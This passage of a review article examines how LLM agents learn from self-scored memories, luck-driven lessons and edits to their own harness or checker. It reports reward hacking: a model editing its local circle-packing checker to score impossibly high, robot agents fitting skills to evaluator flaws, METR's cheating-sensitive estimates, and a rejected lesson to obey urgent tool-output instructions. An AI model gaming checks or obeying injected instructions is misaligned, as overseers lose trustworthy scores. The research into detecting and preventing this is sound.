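- The query returns nothing, or only empty values, although the question expects an answer.
- The query searches for a specific name or phrase that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another episode.

These checks use how the query behaves and what it contains, so the model's false beliefs about whether the query is right need not affect them. They require no reference answer and no further model calls. LUCID leaves the flagged episode in memory and doesn't attempt the question again.

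| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-scored memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-scored memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-scored memory still beat no memory by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions, even though many of the answers it counted as successes were wrong. The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference. The inflated scores seem to have limited the benefit of memory without making it harmful.

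LUCID added another 2.9 points on average, or about 44 questions. It added 1.9 points in the first run (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). The runs used different random task orders, and two runs are too few to show how much the gain varies. In the web-agent experiments, task order alone changed scores by several points.

LUCID changes only the labels, so its gain is the best evidence for the trust channel. Across three memories, 90% of the episodes it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all episodes. At that precision, lowering the flagged episodes' scores helps overall unless a mistaken flag does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. Asadolahi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks miss many wrong queries. The confidence intervals suggest roughly 200 flags in one run and 80 in the other, which would be at most about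 a quarter of the wrong episodes.

The researchers didn't test a self-grader that received the same warning signs, so the model might have graded well if it had known that a query returned nothing. They also didn't test a memory without labels or one with true labels, which would have shown how much the labels matter and how much room for improvement remains. The result comes from one benchmark and one unnamed model.

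### Whether the mistakes compound

Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that errors build up, because wrong memories cause wrong answers, which become new wrong memories. On BIRD, the agent's error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved episodes was a mistake labelled as a success, and 61% when all of them were. A model of this loop predicts that 45% of the supposed successes in memory will be wrong, while a calculation that leaves out the loop gives 28%. The observed share was 42%.

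But the 28% assumes that the agent would get 32% of questions wrong if memory had no effect, and the agent without memory actually got 47.6% wrong. If e is the error rate, the share of accepted episodes that are wrong is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

With e = 0.476, this gives 43%, slightly closer to the observed share than the loop model's prediction. The loop model's match is therefore not evidence that errors compound.

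Shared difficulty could also explain the rise from 32% to 61%. Similar questions often concern the same database and are hard for the same reasons, so an agent that failed on the earlier ones is likely to fail on the next one anyway. The rise appeared within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but those levels can't capture everything that makes a particular database confusing.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested the effect of wrong memories more directly by changing what an agent stores. They ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. One queried medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

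| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that an LLM approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

In all three cases, storing only the memories an LLM approved worked better than storing everything. On the driving task, though, storing nothing new worked better still. Using the true answers instead of an LLM's approval to choose what to store added 2.7 to 13.9 points.

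Correcting a score later may not undo its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a faulty rule doesn't remove the attempts it influenced, and the agent may later derive the same rule from them. Their evidence for this is correlational. LUCID has a similar gap. It can relabel a faulty query, but later queries that copied the fault keep their "success" labels unless they trigger a check themselves.

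## Lessons written after lucky and unlucky runs

An agent can learn wrong lessons even from accurate scores, because luck sometimes makes a good decision fail or a poor one succeed. In those cases, a correctly reported outcome reveals little about the decision. Such cases are common. In the repeated WebArena runs, the same agent often completed a task in one run and failed it in another.

People also judge decisions by their outcomes, an error called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were the same in both versions. In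 *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the bias again in 692 people, even among those who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Learning from an outcome is sometimes justified. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck. You learn something from each draw if you don't know how many of the cards are red, but not if you know that it's an ordinary deck and you put each card back. An agent with a long record of how often its tools work is in nearly the same position as someone who knows the deck, so one more failure should hardly change its choice.

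### An experiment with two tools

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether luck in one run affects an agent's next run through the lesson it writes. The experiment used 256 invented "worlds", each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log gave the results of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Both tools cost the same, and the log was long enough that one more success or failure couldn't change which tool had the better record.

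The experiment had three steps:

1. A script described a previous run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool. The researcher assigned the outcome, a success or a temporary error, so each world had four versions of the run.
2. A language model read the run and wrote a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instructions for successes or for failures, with small changes.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory. It then chose which tool to call first in the next run.

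The memory item could be the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Eleven current models gave about 90,000 answers. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main experiment, which ruled out picking the most striking comparison afterwards.

### After an unlucky failure

The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

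| Item in memory | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Bare instruction to use the worse tool | 15.0% | 17.6% |

A model might switch tools simply because it learns that the last run failed, with or without a lesson. The study's main estimate subtracts that reaction. When the lesson matched the outcome of the previous run, a failure instead of a success raised the rate from 0.1% to 11.6%. With an irrelevant fact in memory, it raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The difference between the two increases is

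(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points,

which the paper gives as an interaction of +0.112 (95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.126). The interval reflects variation between worlds, so a different choice of models could give a result outside it.

The lesson from the failure had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded (0.2%). It changed the models' choices only when they were also told of a failure. Part of this effect could come from mentioning the failure twice, once in the report of the previous run and once in the lesson. A note that repeated the failure without advice would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

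Some of the harmful lessons were reasonable advice. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. A fresh session of Qwen then cited this lesson as its reason for starting the next run with the worse tool, which had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs against 309 for the better one. When its memory held an irrelevant fact instead of the lesson, Qwen quoted those figures and chose the better tool. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a more useful lesson, that one failure in about eight runs was normal for the tool and no reason to switch.

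ReasoningBank's instructions may encourage the first kind of lesson. After a failure, they call for a way to prevent it, and the released code specifies "recovery procedures", but the agents in these runs had made no mistake. In the simulated household, by contrast, the agents that wrote wrong diagnoses were explaining real failures.

### When a failure might be a warning

In half the worlds, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent of each other. The interaction was +0.042 in those worlds and +0.181 in the others.

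If failures are independent, the last one has no bearing on the next run, and choosing the worse tool is clearly a mistake. Without the statement, a failure could be a sign of a fault that hasn't gone away. In one of the worlds, the better tool had succeeded in 87.5% of its runs and the worse one in 60.4%. If the better tool never works during a fault, switching makes sense only when the chance that the fault persists is above

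1 − 60.4/87.5 = 31%.

A chance that high would be hard to justify, because the prompt described both tools as operational and the log as stable for months. But a cautious agent could defend switching, so the +0.112 overstates how many clear errors the lessons caused.

Uncertainty about the failure alone can't explain the effect, because the models with an irrelevant fact in memory had the same ambiguous logs and almost always kept to the better tool. The statement may have influenced the lesson, the choice of tool, or both, since the model had access to it at both stages.

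### After a lucky success

When the previous run had succeeded by luck with the worse tool, the resulting lesson had almost no effect on which tool the models chose next. They chose the worse tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact instead. The interaction was +0.002 (−0.001 to +0.005), far below the analysis plan's limit of 0.10 for a small effect.

This result puts an upper bound on one effect under these conditions, but it doesn't prove that lucky lessons are safe. The interaction measures how much the choice depends on the outcome, so it wouldn't detect a lesson that did equal harm after a success and a failure. The rates show little sign of such harm on average, but DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds when given the lucky lesson and in none when given an irrelevant fact.

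The conditions also made it easy to avoid drawing the wrong lesson from a lucky success, because the log contained hundreds of runs that contradicted any praise for the worse tool. A web agent seldom has a record like that, and the lesson about estimating driving distances, which also came from a success, kept returning on other map tasks. The scripts may have mattered too, because the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one, so a model had less to recommend after a lucky success.

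### Differences between models, and two remedies

The experiment also tested two changes to ReasoningBank's instructions. One added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other used the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

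The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | ReasoningBank lesson | With note on decision quality | Neutral instructions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
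| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Qwen and DeepSeek account for more than half of the 11.6% average. Nakayashiki classed the first six models in the table as letting luck affect their next decision. The effect was below the 0.10 limit for the other five, though probably not zero for Haiku and Luna. Because each model used only lessons it had written itself, a high rate could mean that the model writes poor lessons or that it follows them too readily.

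Under the plan's criterion, the note clearly reduced the harm for three of the six affected models, and the neutral instructions did so for five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. In one world, even after receiving the note, Mistral Large 4 wrote that an agent should switch tools after an error, even if the first tool had the better record.

Unlike ReasoningBank's instructions, the neutral ones use the same wording for both outcomes and allow "no change". They look better, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The remedies might also make agents ignore failures they should learn from. No failure in these worlds meant that a tool had stopped working, so an agent that ignored every failure would have had a perfect score. In real use, that agent would keep calling a broken tool.

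The models' responses to the bare instruction poorly predicted how they would treat their own lessons. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the instruction more than half the time. Kimi K3 never did, and Grok 4.7 did in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet both chose the worse tool in more than 10% of runs after reading their own lessons. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting bad instructions would have missed this problem in Kimi and Grok.

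The harm from one such lesson is probably small. The better tool succeeds 87.5% of the time, so it fails in one run out of eight. If the agent then switches 11.6% of the time to the other tool, which succeeds 27 points less often (60.4%), its overall success rate falls by about 0.4 points. At Qwen's switching rate of 39.1%, it falls by 1.3 points. This assumes that the lesson affects the agent's choice only directly after a failure and that the agent doesn't collect more lessons like it.

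The experiment can't test that assumption, because each model read one lesson, once, and could only choose between two tools. It also had a single author, and no outside researcher had reviewed it. Language models did most of the work, including designing the experiment and writing the analysis code. The main assistant was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that never chose the worse tool in these comparisons. But a fixed rule scored the answers, and the records are public.

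### Treating a lesson as a hypothesis

Even with better instructions, the agent has evidence from only a single run. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each lesson on other tasks before storing it, a method they call falsification-gated self-evolution.

When untested lessons were added to an agent's memory, many helped on tasks similar to the original but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons without clear conditions did the most damage. Keeping only the lessons that improved results on the original task didn't stop errors from building up as the memory grew.

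Their method works as follows:

1. After a task, a language model proposes up to three lessons. Each one specifies when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it.
2. A program selects 8 similar tasks on which the lesson should help, 16 boundary cases chosen to expose its faults, and 16 archived tasks that the agent can already do. Many of the boundary cases resemble the original task but call for different behaviour.
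3. The agent's results with the lesson temporarily in memory are compared with its results without it.
4. The program stores the lesson if it raises the average score on similar tasks by at least 3 points, fails on at most 5% of the boundary cases and costs at most 1 point on the archived tasks.
5. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable kind of case, the program narrows its conditions once and tests it again. Otherwise it discards the lesson.

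One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentions rescheduling. It raised scores on similar tasks by 10.4 points but failed on 3 of the 16 boundary cases, such as requests to create a second event. The program then limited the lesson to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matches. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but none of the boundary cases failed.

Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions that appear in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several similar tasks but failed on 5 of the 16 boundary cases, some of which contained malicious instructions, and the program rejected it.

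### What the tests gain and what they cost

In one run, the program stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on similar tasks but failed on an average of 23% of their boundary cases. An agent that checked only for improvement would have stored those 101 as well.

Tang and colleagues also tested the method with DeepSeek-V3.1, removing one part at a time. They counted a stored lesson as harmful if it made the agent do worse on tasks held back from the tests. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps.

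| Version | Stored lessons that were harmful | WebArena tasks completed | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 39.8% | 78.8% |
| No archived tasks | 8.1% | 38.2% | 76.9% |
| LLM judge instead of the benchmarks' checks | 9.4% | 36.7% | 74.1% |
| No boundary cases | 10.6% | 37.4% | 75.8% |
| Lessons without stated conditions | 11.3% | 35.6% | 72.9% |

The boundary cases cut the share of harmful lessons by about two-thirds, but they added only 2.4 points on WebArena and 3.0 on AppWorld. With GPT-4o, an agent that stored no lessons completed at most 18% of WebArena tasks in the paper's comparison, against 39.2% with the full method, so most of that gap must come from something other than the boundary cases. The models are also old, and the GPT-5-mini agent in the earlier web experiments completed 54.8% of WebArena tasks with no memory.

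The result with the LLM judge shows that the tests are only as reliable as the evaluator they use. The full method relied on the benchmarks' own checks, which an agent in real use normally doesn't have. Repeating a check on more tasks also won't reveal a consistent fault in it, such as WebArena's rejection of "$0.00".

Using more tasks helps reduce the influence of luck. In repeated runs, the typical stored lesson had an effect in the same direction more than 90% of the time, while many rejected lessons helped in some runs and hurt in others.

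Sixteen boundary cases are still few. A single failure is 6.25%, above the 5% limit, so a lesson has to pass all 16. One that does harm in a tenth of such cases would manage this 18.5% of the time. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 5%, the program would need 59 cases without a failure. The paper proves a guarantee for a stricter rule that allows for the small number of tests, but the experiments used the raw rates. (The stored lessons in the run above failed on 1.28% of boundary cases on average. That should be impossible with 16 cases and a 5% limit, so some lessons must have faced more cases or a looser limit.)

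Luck can also make the program reject a good lesson. Suppose a lesson is harmless, and the agent succeeds on each archived task 87.5% of the time with or without it. If the agent attempts each task once with the lesson and once without, there is a 10.9% chance on any one task that it succeeds without the lesson and fails with it. One such loss is enough for rejection, so the lesson would pass all 16 archived tasks only about 16% of the time. Repeated attempts make these chance losses smaller, but chance gains can't offset them because the measure of damage ignores gains. Tang and colleagues reduce the problem by using the same random seeds with and without the lesson, where the benchmark allows it.

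The method also requires a lot of testing. It typically needed 20 to 40 checks for each proposed lesson, and each check follows an attempt at a whole task. Since the program stored only 27% of the proposed lessons, that comes to roughly 70 to 150 checks per stored lesson. ReasoningBank makes only one judgement per task. Choosing cases to suit the lesson avoids some of the testing. With about eight tests, targeted cases exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as random ones. This much testing is easiest to justify for an agent that does the same kinds of task very often. For rare tasks, there may not be enough similar ones to test a lesson on.

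## Agents that rewrite their own harness or evaluator

The agents described so far could change their answers and their stored lessons, but not the software around them. In a newer type of system, a language model edits this software, called the harness, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and control code. The cycle resembles a retry loop. An agent attempts a batch of tasks, a model reads the records and proposes an edit, and a program keeps the edit if it passes a test, usually by raising the score. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) reports that such edits raised scores by an average of 14.5 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but warns that they can lead to reward hacking. The risk is greater if the model can also edit the checker that does the scoring.

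### Two faults in a circle-packing checker

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, built a system called HASE in which one small model, Qwen3-8B, can either submit a solution or edit parts of its harness. On some problems those parts include the checker. (HASE also trains the model's weights as it goes, which Reflexion doesn't.)

One of the problems was circle packing, where the model has to fit circles into a square with sides of length 1 without overlaps. The scores match a standard version of the problem with 26 circles, where the score is the sum of the radii.

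HASE scores every attempt with a local checker, which was incomplete at the start and which the model can edit. It also has an outside checker, which applies the true rules and which the model can't edit, but it consults this checker only at the end of each phase of the search.

| What the local checker tested | Local score | Outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid numbers and radii, but not boundaries or overlaps | 35.459643 | 0 |
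| Boundaries too, and overlaps above 10⁻⁸ | 2.607072 | 2.607072 |
| The same, with a later solution | above 0 | 0 |
| Boundaries, and overlaps above 10⁻¹² | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

A score of 35 should have looked suspicious even without an outside check. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, so the sum of the 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, and the model's score was about 12 times that limit.

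The second exploit was tiny by comparison. The repaired checker let two circles overlap by up to a hundred-millionth of the square's side, while the task allowed only a ten-thousandth of that. Shrinking every radius by half the overlap the checker permitted would make such a packing valid, so the loose tolerance can't have added more than 0.00000013 to the score. The model's program may simply have pushed the circles to the limit it was given, as numerical optimisers do, but the outside checker still gave the packing zero.

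After the second repair, the search reached a valid score of 2.635983, which matches the best result from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.

The repairs worked as follows:

1. At the end of a phase, HASE sends selected solutions to the outside checker.
2. If the two scores disagree, it adds the solution to a list of mismatches.
3. The model proposes edits to the local checker. Its reward depends on how many more of the listed mismatches the edited checker gets right.
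4. A program accepts an edit only if it resolves more mismatches, keeps the checker's interface intact and doesn't spoil the cases that the checker already handled.

When there is no mismatch, editing the checker earns nothing. The model therefore can't raise its reward just by making the checker more lenient.

### What the outside check has to provide

This method needs a check that is correct and out of the model's reach. HASE also has to apply that check to a solution that exposes the fault. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired checker is known to be right only on the cases seen so far.

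The code they published contains an example. Programs represent an undefined result as "not a number", and any test of whether that value is larger or smaller than another comes out false. The checker from phase 3 accepts a circle only if its boundary comparisons are true, so it would reject a circle with an undefined radius. The checker from phase 6 rejects a circle only if a comparison is true, so it would accept the same circle. The edit that corrected the tolerance seems to have opened a new gap, unless another part of the program catches undefined numbers. (An undefined radius would also make the total score undefined, so this gap may be harmless.)

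If HASE sends only high-scoring solutions to be checked, which would be natural, it won't find good solutions that the local checker wrongly rejected.

For circle packing, the researchers could have used the outside checker all along, since its rules take only about 20 lines of code. The experiment demonstrates a repair method that would be more useful where the true check is slow or limited, such as a leaderboard that accepts a few submissions a week. The method wouldn't work for the college essays, because the only trusted judges were people and even they could disagree.

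A fault can produce a plausible score. In a second test, the model had to place 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Luo and colleagues deliberately left out the boundary check. The model placed points far outside the triangle and scored 0.027076 locally but zero on the outside evaluation. After the repair, it found a valid solution that scored 0.036082, higher than the invalid one's local score.

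In a run with the model's weights frozen, HASE also repaired the checker, but the best valid score stopped at 0.021880. This suggests that repairing a checker doesn't require training, although training may help the model find better solutions afterwards. The comparison is based on one reported run with training and one without.

Scoring an attempt in which an agent cheated on a benchmark takes more judgement than scoring an invalid packing, which clearly deserves zero, and the choice can greatly change the result. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR didn't consider these figures robust, and it had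 already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A loop that selected its edits by a score this sensitive to cheating could raise that score far more by finding a new way to cheat than by improving the agent.

### Robot skills that passed their tests

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a much longer run in which the agents couldn't edit the evaluator. Coding agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, wrote the software for a robot in a simulated kitchen. They could write new skills and install external models for vision and planning, but only humans could repair the evaluators, tests and memory.

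The main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. Over 123 rounds and several weeks, the agents got 57 changes accepted. The robot failed all 486 attempts at this task and all 256 attempts at putting an item in a cabinet. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts at putting an item in the sink, but in 9 of those 14 an earlier step had failed. Most of the sink successes were accidents in which the gripper opened too early and the object fell in.

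Several of the agents' changes were adapted to mistakes in the evaluator. The evaluator judged that the robot had parked close enough to reach an object if the object was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. One agent wrote a skill that parked the robot at the very edge of this range. In 276 recorded successes, the object was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres from the base, and the arm then couldn't reach it. The description of the robot also left out the lift in its torso, the only mechanism that could bring the top shelf within reach.

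Wang doesn't regard this as deliberate reward hacking, because the agent followed its instructions exactly and the instructions were wrong. But as with reward hacking, the parking score rose while the robot came no closer to completing the task.

A correction to the evaluator early in the run had the opposite effect. The condiments started out of view, but the agent kept trying to choose better among similar-looking objects the robot could see. After a human changed the evaluator to report that the target wasn't visible from any camera, the agent asked for a model that chooses viewpoints and fixed a bug in it. By round 16, the robot looked around when it couldn't see its target.

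The acceptance tests also had faults. A code change first had to fix a recorded failure when the simulator replayed it, and then had to perform well enough on fresh scenes. If the old skill already did well on the fresh scenes, the change didn't have to improve on it. Between rounds 40 and 65, 22 changes passed with no wins or losses on the fresh scenes, so the program in effect accepted them for fixing failures that the agent had studied while writing them. An agent can pass such a test by fitting its code to one or two scenes.

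The replay test was also too strict in one respect. A change had to fix at least 60% of a problem's recorded failures, but most problems had only one or two, so fixing one of two was not enough. Of the rejected changes, 119 had fixed at least one failure. Results on the fresh scenes were noisy. When Wang's system repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had given different results, 16 of the differences disappeared.

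Even a sound improvement could leave the task score unchanged. If a change raises the success rate of one step by Δp, the success rate of the whole task rises by

(chance of reaching the step) × Δp × (chance of completing all later steps).

In the later rounds, only 2.7% of fridge attempts got through the first four steps. Even if every later step always worked, raising the fifth step's success rate by 50 percentage points would have added about 1.4 points to the success rate for the whole task. In round 118, the program accepted a grasping skill that had won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded.

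### Ideas recorded as failures before anyone tried them

The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The agents tried to compensate with geometric rules, and the skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts at one version of the problem, the new code always fixed one of the two recorded scenes but never the other. Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model, correctly identified the top shelf in all four camera views that Wang gave it.

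The agents could request new models, and they asked for better ones. They were allowed to save a request in either of two places, but the system treated anything saved in one of them as a code change. It tested the request, found that the robot behaved the same as before, and stored the idea as a failed attempt. This happened to 88 proposals, 46 of them about finding the right part of the fridge. On 15 occasions, an agent declined to work on a problem because its history made it seem that a request was already on file.

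The wrong reflections in ALFWorld at least came from real attempts. Here the system stored evidence against ideas that nobody had tried. Wang's remedy is to give every hypothesis one of five labels:

- tested and rejected
- untestable
- failed because of infrastructure
- pending
- never run

Only a "tested and rejected" result is evidence against the idea. A developer could apply the same labels to a web agent's lessons, for example to distinguish failures caused by a bad search strategy from those caused by a page that didn't load.

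Correct labels don't guarantee useful results. After humans repaired the memory, a research agent installed a series of new models, including some for finding the top shelf, but the robot never called them because no skill's code used them. Wang also hasn't tested the effect of the labels on their own, and suggests replaying the agents' past decisions with true and false labels to see how much the labels affect those decisions.

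The study is a single run without controls. Humans made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every accepted change, while the models and tasks also changed. Wang's records show how particular decisions went wrong, but not how much each fault contributed to the robot's failure.

### Shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark

Developers often test a new harness on tasks they held back from the search. This catches an edit that hard-codes particular answers, but not one that relies on a pattern found throughout the benchmark, since the held-back tasks share that pattern.

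*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, 95.2% of the statements that give a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. An agent whose harness makes it check the line before each table will find most units quickly, but it may do worse if the search tool returns the same text in a different format.

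Their method, CHASE, tests for such shortcuts while the harness is evolving:

1. A model called the Proposer edits the harness to raise its score.
2. Another model, the Challenger, changes how the benchmark presents its tasks, looking for a change that shrinks the new harness's gain.
3. A program checks that the questions, answers, evidence and scoring are still the same.
4. If the gain also shrinks on fresh tasks, the program adds the changed benchmark to an archive.
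5. From then on, a new harness must keep its gain, within a set tolerance, on every version in the archive.

A changed format can make a task harder for any agent, so Zhu and colleagues compare gains over the initial harness instead of raw scores. The loss is

(new − initial, standard version) − (new − initial, changed version).

The table compares CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a method that checks its edits on held-back tasks. The changed version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, formats the problem descriptions differently and reorders the fields in the tools' output. The changed version of Syn-Ledger, an artificial set of bookkeeping tasks with planted shortcuts, removes those shortcuts. The figures are percentages of tasks solved and gains in points.

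| Benchmark and harness | Standard version | Changed version | Gain, standard | Gain, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, initial | 56.19 | 57.14 | | |
| SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve | 64.76 | 60.95 | 8.57 | 3.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, CHASE | 67.62 | 67.62 | 11.43 | 10.48 |
| Syn-Ledger, initial | 81.89 | 15.22 | | |
| Syn-Ledger, HarnessEvolve | 93.59 | 18.27 | 11.70 | 3.04 |
| Syn-Ledger, CHASE | 87.18 | 38.30 | 5.29 | 23.08 |

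The percentages make the SWE-Bench Pro result look more striking than it is, because it comes from 21 tasks with five attempts each. HarnessEvolve's advantage over the initial harness fell from nine attempts to four, and CHASE's fell from twelve to eleven. The comparison also favours CHASE, which had to keep its gain under this same change, while HarnessEvolve had never been exposed to it.

Syn-Ledger is a fairer test, because the researchers knew which shortcuts they had planted and could remove them all. HarnessEvolve scored 6 points higher than CHASE on the standard version, but 20 points lower without the shortcuts. Even the initial harness fell from 82% to 15%. Measuring only gains over the initial harness would hide that drop, because the calculation subtracts any points the initial harness already got from shortcuts.

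On OfficeQA, the first edited harness gained 8.16 points on 49 questions. When the Challenger changed the format of the search results, the edited harness scored 5.10 points below the initial harness. CHASE dropped it and eventually found another that met its conditions, but the final version gained less than one point on 76 new questions. Most of the 8.16-point gain may have come from a shortcut, or from luck on a small set of questions.

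Someone also has to decide what counts as a shortcut. If a company's reports will always put units above tables, an agent for that company should use that fact. The changed benchmark is useful only for testing features that could differ when the agent is in use.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on how much of a gain could vanish on an ideal benchmark without shortcuts. The bound has little practical value at these sample sizes. With two versions in the archive and 95% confidence, its margin of error is about 129 percentage points for 21 tasks and 41 points for the 208 Syn-Ledger test tasks.

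### Keeping every edit that runs

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that accepts changes to an agent's harness without comparing the new version's score with the old version's. The harness starts as 49 lines of Python with a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a simple loop. In each round, a model attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks, reads the full records and edits the harness it runs on. A program accepts the new version if it completes a trial run and stays within a limit on new lines.

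After five rounds, Xu tested the harnesses on tasks that the models hadn't used.

| Model | Initial harness | After five rounds | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75% | 59.01% | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, average of three runs | 55.69% | 60.64% | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18% | 55.12% | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47% | 37.24% | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

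The two stronger models' harnesses ended up performing about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which engineers built. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness also gained an average of 12.47 points on five unseen benchmarks. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90% because the new harness shortened long outputs that had crashed the old one. The average gain on the other four was 1.58 points, which could be due to chance.

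A loop without a score test is well suited to fixing faults like these crashes, because the error is obvious in the records and the fix is unlikely to do harm. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from attempts that had previously crashed or timed out, while more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from attempts that had ended in a wrong answer.

GPT-5.6 Luna's loss began in the first round, when it added code that deletes parts of the conversation when it gets too long. The idea was reasonable, but the code could delete information the agent still needed, including a user's requests, so attempts took longer. Luna blamed the longer attempts on useless repetition and cut the history further. Over three more rounds, Luna cut the amount kept after a deletion from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%. As with the frozen reflections in ALFWorld,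 each failure seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis, but here each edit also made the next failure more likely.

Stronger models made similar mistakes. After the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol edited its harness for two more rounds on a new set of tasks, along with 20 old ones that it had already solved. Its last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, impossible to complete, and its score there fell from 47% to 38%. None of the old tasks came from that category. They were spread evenly over five benchmarks, so only four came from GAIA2. If a category makes up a fifth of a benchmark, four random tasks will miss it 41% of the time.

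Xu names three drawbacks. A fix for the latest failures can have side effects that show up only in later batches. Accepting edits without validation leaves everything to the model's judgement. The models were also free to change anything, but their changes varied little. None added sub-agents or a library of skills, although the prompt mentioned them as examples.

### How much validation is enough

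Xu hasn't found an affordable way to validate each edit. With 60 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two harnesses has a standard error of about 9 points if their attempts are independent, so a real gain of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Testing both versions on the same tasks helps, but one batch is usually still not enough.

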